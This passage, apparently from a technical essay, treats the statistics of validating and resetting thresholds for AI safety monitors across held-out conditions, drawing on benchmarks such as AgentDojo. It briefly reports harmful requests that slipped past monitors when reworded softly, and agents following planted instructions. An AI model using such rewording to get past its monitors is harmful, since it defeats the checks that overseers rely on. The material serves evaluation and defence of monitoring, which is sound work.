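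*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) offers a way to decide what to count. It divides the features of an experiment into fixed factors, which the claim holds constant, and random factors, whose other values the claim is meant to cover. In one example, the experimenters fix the number of worked examples in a prompt and draw the pieces' starting position at random. Their conclusion can extend to other starting positions, but not to prompts with a different number of worked examples.

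For a threshold, the sample size is the number of new values of whichever factor the claim generalises over:

| Claim about the threshold (invented grid) | New independent units | Upper limit on the failure rate if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| It works in new conditions, if all six were independent | 6 | 39% |
| It works on new training methods | 2 (C and D) | 78% |
| It works in later periods | 1 (period 2) | 95% |

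The result for later periods provides almost no evidence, because anything unusual that happened in period 2 would have affected A2, B2, C2 and D2 together.

The limits also assume that the tested methods are a random sample of the methods that will matter later. Developers instead test the methods they have, which are usually older and better known. If future methods differ more from A and B than C and D do, the true failure rate could exceed these limits.

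### How much can two pilot conditions reveal?

A developer could try to use the pilot set to estimate how much conditions vary, and then choose the test size accordingly. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides formulas for this. The formulas treat each cluster as one independent unit, allow any dependence inside it, and use the variance in pilot data to plan a larger test. However, the paper's intervals are approximations that become accurate as the number of clusters grows, and the invented pilot set has only two conditions.

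If rates are normally distributed across conditions, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two conditions, and from 0.62 to 2.5 times the estimate with six.

The simple quantile threshold allows exactly ten false alarms in the pilot set. If these split five and five between A1 and B1, the estimated variation between conditions is zero and the prediction limit for a third condition is 1.0%. If they split three and seven, the limit is 5.4%. When the two conditions have identical true rates, a five–five split occurs about 25% of the time and a three–seven split, in either direction, about 23%, so the developer's conclusion about new conditions would depend mostly on chance.

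Two conditions are also too few to set a threshold that protects new ones. Suppose that for each pilot condition, the developer finds the score that 1% of its safe transcripts exceed, and uses the highest of these scores as the threshold. If a new condition is exchangeable with A1 and B1, it has a one in three chance of needing a higher threshold than either. This method is conformal risk control with whole conditions as the units. As with the prediction limit, reducing the chance to 5% takes 19 pilot conditions, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. More transcripts from A1 and B1 would make the threshold more accurate for those two conditions but wouldn't change the one in three chance that a new condition needs a higher one.

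The number of conditions also limits claims about detection. Suppose a developer has three safe and three dangerous conditions, and the monitor's average score is higher in every dangerous condition than in any safe one. If the scores were unrelated to danger, all 20 ways of choosing which three conditions score highest would be equally likely. This perfect separation therefore gives a one-sided p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, which is the smallest possible even with thousands of transcripts per condition. If the developer would also have accepted low scores as a sign of danger, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With four conditions of each kind, the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

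### Gao's audit of four benchmarks

Gao had to decide what counts as an independent unit in four real datasets, one of which had too few units to set any threshold. The datasets cover high-stakes requests (MUP), refusals by a language model (LASR), agents that may follow planted instructions (AgentDojo), and agents that use a web browser (ST-WebAgentBench). Gao used the certified order-statistic rule from the earlier section, with 95% confidence.

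| Dataset | Independent safe units for calibration | False-positive rate on test data, 5% target | False-positive rate on test data, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| LASR | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.0% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The ST-WebAgentBench test data contained 2,237 scored moments, each just before an agent acted, from 173 runs. Many runs were variants of the same task template, so Gao counted templates. Only 23 safe templates were available for calibration, but the rule requires at least 59 for a 5% target and 29 for a 10% target. Without enough templates, the monitor has no threshold and never raises an alarm, and Gao points out that the resulting false-positive rate of zero is not a success. The monitor's AUROC of 0.874 does not reflect the shortage of templates.

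AgentDojo had enough units, but the threshold still didn't transfer. Gao set it at the fifth largest of 100 safe calibration scores, which certified a false-positive rate of at most 8.9% on new cases of the same kind. On the test data, the threshold flagged 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 10.6% to 29.3%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. A larger calibration set of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the two sets of cases evidently differed.

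The AgentDojo cases come from four groups of tasks, each set in a different simulated workplace. At the 5% target, a comparison monitor that reads visible text raised two false alarms, both in the group that uses the messaging service Slack. Its false-positive rate was 14.3% in that group and 2.7% overall. An operator who wants to add a fifth kind of workplace has evidence from only four workplaces, no matter how many cases each contains.

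The number of units also depends on what one alarm interrupts. In the main AgentDojo analysis, each case is ten attempts at the same task. Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case, once for each of the ten random seeds. Only four of these ten analyses had enough safe cases to set a threshold for a 5% target.

None of the four datasets reached the top rung of Gao's ladder of claims, but Gao describes them as case studies and doesn't estimate how often monitors fail in deployment. Even if they had been a random sample, zero successes in four would be consistent with a success rate of up to 53%.

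### When are a few conditions enough?

When a claim covers only the conditions already tested, the number of transcripts is the right sample size. "The threshold flagged 1.5% of safe transcripts across these six conditions" is such a claim, and the interval of 1.1% to 2.0% is a fair measure of its precision. Anglin makes the same distinction for classifiers of people's writing. If researchers will only apply the classifier to the people in their dataset, it doesn't need to work for anyone else.

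A company that trains models only by methods A and B could reasonably treat method as fixed and ignore C and D, but it could not treat the period as fixed, because it will use the threshold after the test has ended. A purely descriptive claim is therefore rarely enough to justify deploying a monitor, although it may be all that the evidence supports.

Medical guidance on sample size mostly concerns precision within one population. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 patients who have the outcome being predicted, and ideally 200 or more. The recommendation comes from repeatedly sampling the records of more than two million British patients and comparing each model's performance in the samples with its performance in the full database. Many published studies had fewer patients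 with the outcome, including one that had a single such patient and reported perfect ranking, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

Later work has moved away from such rules of thumb. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found simulations more reliable for choosing a sample size, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley and colleagues) recommends calculations tailored to the model and its setting.

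By analogy, a developer might collect 100 to 200 dangerous transcripts in each condition to measure the detection rate there, but this wouldn't reduce the number of conditions needed. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman sampled patients from a single database, so their figure of 100 can't reflect how much performance varies between databases. They do note that success in diverse settings makes success in related, untested settings more likely.

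A single condition can also refute a claim. If a developer says the threshold keeps the false-positive rate near 1% under any training method, D2 is a counterexample. If the true rate were 1%, a condition would produce 16 or more false alarms less than once in 10,000 tests, so chance isn't a plausible explanation, even though D2 was the worst of six conditions.

D2 is much weaker evidence that a true rate can exceed the 2% limit. If all six conditions had a true rate of exactly 2%, at least one would produce 16 or more false alarms about 25% of the time. The developer could settle this by scoring another 500 safe transcripts from D2 with the same threshold.

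One failure is also poor evidence about how often the threshold fails. Kaur measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose the threshold fails in either 20% or 10% of conditions. Six passes have a likelihood ratio of 0.49, so they roughly halve the odds in favour of 20%. One failure in six has a ratio of 1.11, which leaves the odds almost unchanged.

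Kaur finds that whether a clean result or a single harmful answer is stronger evidence depends on how rare failures are. When a 520-prompt benchmark is used to choose between one harm rate and half that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence if the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and a single harmful answer is stronger if it is below. But if the question is whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproduced example is nearly conclusive, while a clean result is almost no evidence that the model can't.

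## What does resetting the threshold do to the evidence?

Resetting a threshold with held-out data makes those data part of the pilot set. The test result for the old threshold is still valid, but the new threshold needs its own test on data that were not used to choose it. A reset often brings the false-positive rate back to its target, but it can't fix a monitor whose scores no longer separate dangerous items from safe ones.

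### Resetting after a failed condition

In the previous section's invented results, the frozen threshold passed in five held-out conditions and failed in D2, with 16 false alarms among 500 safe transcripts. Suppose the developer applies the quantile rule to D2 with the same 1% target. The new threshold is the sixth largest score in D2, so it gives exactly five false alarms there, whatever the scores are. Its true false-alarm rate in D2 averages 1.2%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.1%.

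*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier* (2021) makes the same point about software that recognises voices. If developers set the threshold so that 1% of comparisons between different speakers exceed it, that rate is certain only on the data they used to set it.

After the reset, D2 passes because of how the developer chose the threshold. Reporting six passes out of six would still lower the 95% upper limit on the share of new conditions that fail from 58% to 39%.

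The reset raised the threshold, which can't increase the false-positive rate, so the old false-positive rates still hold as maximums. A2, for example, can't produce more than the three false alarms it had before. But the detection rate may have fallen in every condition, so the developer has to measure it again. If the reset had lowered the threshold, the old detection rates would hold as minimums and the false-positive rates would need new tests.

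The new threshold is probably better than the old one. Suppose D2 needs the highest threshold of the eight conditions, and a ninth condition is exchangeable with them. The chance that the ninth needs an even higher threshold is one in nine, compared with one in three when the developer had only A1 and B1. But the developer gave up a test to get this improvement, and needs at least one more condition to test the new threshold.

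### One number or a procedure?

A developer who expects operators to reset the threshold in every new condition is making a claim about a procedure, which may produce a different number each time. An example is "An operator who labels 250 local safe transcripts and applies the quantile rule will get a false-positive rate below 2%." With a fixed threshold, the claim is about one number, such as "A threshold of 61 keeps the false-positive rate below 2%."

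The bound that Chen and colleagues derive from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality supports a claim about the procedure of setting a threshold on new, independent safe items. They present this procedure as a possible way to deploy their detector, but they did not use it in their experiments.

A developer can freeze the procedure for setting a threshold instead of the threshold itself. Before testing, the developer writes down how operators will sample and label local transcripts, how many they need, which rule they will use to set the threshold, how often they will reset it, and what they will do if they have too few transcripts. To test the procedure, the developer splits the transcripts from each held-out condition into two parts, resets the threshold on one and counts false alarms in the other.

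Suppose the developer of the invented grid uses 250 safe transcripts from each condition to reset the threshold and the other 250 to test it. A condition still passes if its observed rate is at most 2%, or five false alarms. Even if the two halves are exchangeable, a given condition passes only 86% of the time under the simple quantile rule, and all six pass only 40% of the time. Setting the threshold at the largest of 300 scores and testing it on the remaining 200 raises those chances to 99% and 94%, but the monitor will miss more of the dangerous transcripts.

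These chances are the same however much scores differ between conditions, because each condition gets its own threshold. If the developer shuffles the transcripts before dividing them, the false-positive test therefore measures little besides sampling error. The test is more informative if the developer resets the threshold on the earliest transcripts and scores the later ones, as an operator would have to. A procedure can fail such a test. Khilar's weekly resets from recent traffic still gave about five times the target rate in large windows. The number of independent conditions still limits what the developer can claim about new ones.

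Each reset also adds another chance of error. Gao notes that the certified order-statistic rule doesn't give a joint guarantee over a series of redeployments. If an operator resets every month with 95% confidence each time, and the resets are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve thresholds exceeds its limit can be as high as 46%. An operator with a 1% target would need at least 546 independent safe units per month, instead of 299, to keep that chance below 5%.

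### What does a lower false-positive rate cost?

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* shows that resetting a threshold on one dataset can make it miss its target rate on another. Thresholds set to flag 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the researchers had filtered in the same way. They then reset each monitor to flag 1% of the LMSYS sample. The new thresholds were higher and flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat.

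To measure the effect on detection, the researchers used 344 harmful requests that Gemma-4-31B refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. A request counted as leaked if the monitor let it through in a wording that the model answered.

| Monitor | Leaks with WildChat threshold | Leaks with LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
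| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

Every monitor let more requests through after the reset. The best monitor until then, gpt-oss-safeguard, went from letting through 47% to 78%. The monitors themselves had not changed, so the increase reflects the different safe prompts used to set the thresholds.

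Neither sample suits every operator. About 79% of the LMSYS prompts were in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal information. The study doesn't establish whether these differences caused the higher scores. An operator whose traffic resembles WildChat would detect less with the LMSYS thresholds and get fewer false alarms than the budget allows.

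Some monitors are also hard to reset precisely. Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so close to 1 that its 1% threshold lies within a hundred-millionth of 1. Its verdict changed between runs at the same threshold on 17% to 25% of requests, so the researchers took a majority vote of three runs.

A reset can also lower the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues applied HiddenDetect, which reads a model's hidden states, to Mistral. With a threshold set on curated prompts, it flagged 2.6% of real users' benign prompts and caught 3.7% of attacks. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts raised these rates to 7.2% and 9.4%. The reset had the opposite effect on GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known examples. On the same model, GradSafe's false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to about 5%, and its detection rate fell from 75% to 35%.

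### When the ranking has failed

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a monitor may fail on new data. In a threshold shift, the scores of safe items move relative to the threshold, and resetting the threshold can correct the false-positive rate. In a ranking collapse, the monitor no longer scores dangerous items above safe ones, so moving the threshold only trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse.

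The researchers studied models that accept an image together with a request. Asking how to serve a dish, for example, is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but unsafe if it shows spoiled food. They trained linear probes on one of two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, and set each probe's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on that benchmark. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the other benchmark. They ran 16 tests, one for each combination of two models, four layers and two directions of transfer.

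Thresholds set on VSCBench and applied unchanged to MSSBench gave false-positive rates between 1.7% and 13.6%. In the other direction, the rates ranged from about 55% to 79.5%. Resetting each threshold on benign examples from the new benchmark brought all 16 rates to between 4.2% and 5.1%.

The detection rate remained poor after the reset, at between 6.4% and 14.4% averaged over the four layers. Even the best threshold that Zhang and colleagues could choose using the new benchmark's labels, at the same 5% target, gave a rate of only 6.9% to 14.8%. The AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

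The table shows one layer of the Qwen3-VL-8B model.

| Direction | Frozen: false positives / detection | Reset: false positives / detection | Best possible detection at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench to VSCBench | 79.5% / 91.1% | 5.1% / 12.8% | 12.8% | 0.63 |
| VSCBench to MSSBench | 2.3% / 9.9% | 5.0% / 16.6% | 17.2% | 0.58 |

In the first row, the probe flagged nearly everything, so its 91.1% detection rate is unimpressive. In the second row, the frozen threshold would pass a test that measured only false positives, even though the probe missed about 90% of dangerous items.

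Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they set each threshold and measured its false-positive rate on the same benign examples, so the reset rates of 4.2% to 5.1% do not estimate what an operator would get. Elsewhere in the study, they trained probes and set thresholds on separate parts of a single benchmark, and the false-positive rate on unseen photographs ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%. That range is a better guide to the accuracy of a local reset with a few hundred benign examples.

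Probes trained on the new benchmark caught between 34% and 89% of dangerous items, but the highest figures come from tests in which many photographs had also appeared in training. On unseen photographs, they caught 30% to 41%. This was still clearly better than resetting the old probe's threshold, but the advantage was smaller.

The study's criterion for a successful reset was a false-positive rate between 2% and 10% and a detection rate at least 60% of the best possible. All 16 resets met it because the best possible detection rate was very low. A criterion for deciding whether a monitor is useful should also include an absolute minimum detection rate.

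A developer can try to restore the ranking by retraining the probe, but this changes the scores as well as the threshold. The old error rates then don't apply to the new monitor, even as upper or lower limits.

### Three results side by side

Developers should report three results for each held-out condition, all measured on the same scoring data:

- The frozen result uses the threshold from the pilot set.
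- The reset result uses a threshold derived from separate data in the new condition.
- The best possible result uses the threshold that, in hindsight, gives the highest detection rate within the false-positive budget.

The last of these is a diagnostic rather than a rate an operator can expect, because choosing that threshold requires the labels of the scoring data.

The invented examples below show how to tell the causes of failure apart. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the target false-positive rate is 1%. In the pilot set, safe cases score 20 on average and dangerous cases 55, so the frozen threshold is 43.3 and the detection rate is 88%.

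| Change in the new condition (invented) | Frozen: false positives / detection | Reset: false positives / detection | Best possible detection at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 10 | 9% / 99% | 1% / 88% | 88% |
| All scores rise by 10, but the reset sample has unusually high safe scores | 9% / 99% | 0.04% / 57% | 88% |
| Safe scores average 45 and dangerous scores 50 | 57% / 75% | 1% / 3% | 3% |
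| Dangerous scores fall to an average of 35 | 1% / 20% | 1% / 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the reset works and the problem was a threshold shift. In the second, a good threshold exists but the reset missed it, so the operator needs a larger or more representative sample. In the last two rows, even the best threshold catches few dangerous items, so the developer has to improve the score or accept more false alarms. The AUROC and the detection rate at a slightly larger budget help the developer choose. For the Llama-2 jailbreaks described in the first section, a slightly larger budget was enough to catch every attack.

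Researchers who build detectors of fake speech already report two of these results. *QBFF* (2026) uses a weighted error in which accepting a fake recording counts ten times as much as rejecting a genuine one. It reports this error at a fixed threshold alongside the lowest error any threshold could have achieved, and the difference is the error added by using the fixed threshold. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) calls the loss that remains at the ideal threshold discrimination loss, and the loss added by using a different threshold calibration loss. The reset result also shows how much of the calibration loss an operator could recover with a realistic amount of local data.

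Gao asks three similar questions about an alarm: whether there are enough safe units to certify a threshold, whether any valid threshold would catch enough dangerous cases, and whether the calibration data match the deployment data. More calibration data can help with the first problem but may do nothing for the other two. In the refusal dataset, Gao required 80% detection. At a 5% target, the certified threshold caught 71.9% of dangerous cases and the less strict simple quantile caught 74.8%, so certification alone didn't explain the shortfall. Using more of the data for calibration didn't fix the shortfall.

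### Should every threshold be local?

Some researchers argue that operators should always set thresholds on their own data. On this view, a test with a frozen threshold is too strict, because it rejects a monitor for an error that an operator could easily correct. Tehabsim and colleagues treat calibration data as part of a detector's security configuration and recommend data that reflect realistic user traffic.

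*CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries for omissions and other errors, recommends recalibration even though its thresholds transferred fairly well. With the omission thresholds, risk stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers between datasets and reached 15.5% in the other. Risk had been well below the limit on the original data, which left room for it to rise. But the formal guarantee no longer applied on the new datasets, and the thresholds were inefficient there because the developers had chosen them for a different balance between risk and reviewers' workload. A frozen threshold can therefore stay within its risk limit and still be less efficient than one set on the new data.

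Medicine has a similar debate. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports growing calls to test AI models at each clinical site before use and to keep checking them afterwards. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool is ever fully validated, and suggests updating or recalibrating a tool, or making versions for particular populations, when performance differs. But a hospital can validate a model locally without setting a local threshold. If it tests the model's existing threshold, it is running a frozen test in which the hospital is the held-out condition.

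The main argument against resetting the threshold is that many users will not or cannot do it. An operator can't recalibrate for an attack before seeing examples of it. Biswas tested published prompt-injection detectors without recalibration to learn what happens when a practitioner chooses a reasonable threshold on ordinary direct prompts and the attacks then change.

Even safe data can be scarce. Gao's AgentDojo test set contained 75 safe cases. Certifying a new threshold for a 5% false-positive rate would use at least 59 of them, leaving at most 16 to test it.

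The shortage is worse when the rule needs labelled dangerous examples. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), on safety limits for agents that use tools, notes that with few labelled violations, conformal calibration can meet a strict limit on misses only by blocking every action. With nine labelled violations, for instance, it must block every action to guarantee a miss rate below 10%.

Operators could avoid labelling by resetting the threshold on all recent traffic, but the monitor could then miss many dangerous transcripts. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of 1,000 recent transcripts exceed it, and 20 of the transcripts are dangerous. Only ten transcripts raise an alarm, so the monitor misses at least half of the dangerous ones even if it scores them all above the safe ones. If dangerous transcripts became more common and the operator kept resetting the threshold, the alarm rate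 would still stay near 1%.

The work needed to reset a threshold depends on what has changed. After a model update, an operator can rerun stored safe prompts, whose labels still apply, as Shire and Kim did. A new group of users requires new transcripts and new labels. A developer who recommends local thresholds should therefore test the reset procedure with the amount of data that users are likely to have. The developer should also report how the supplied threshold performs unchanged, for users who can't reset it.
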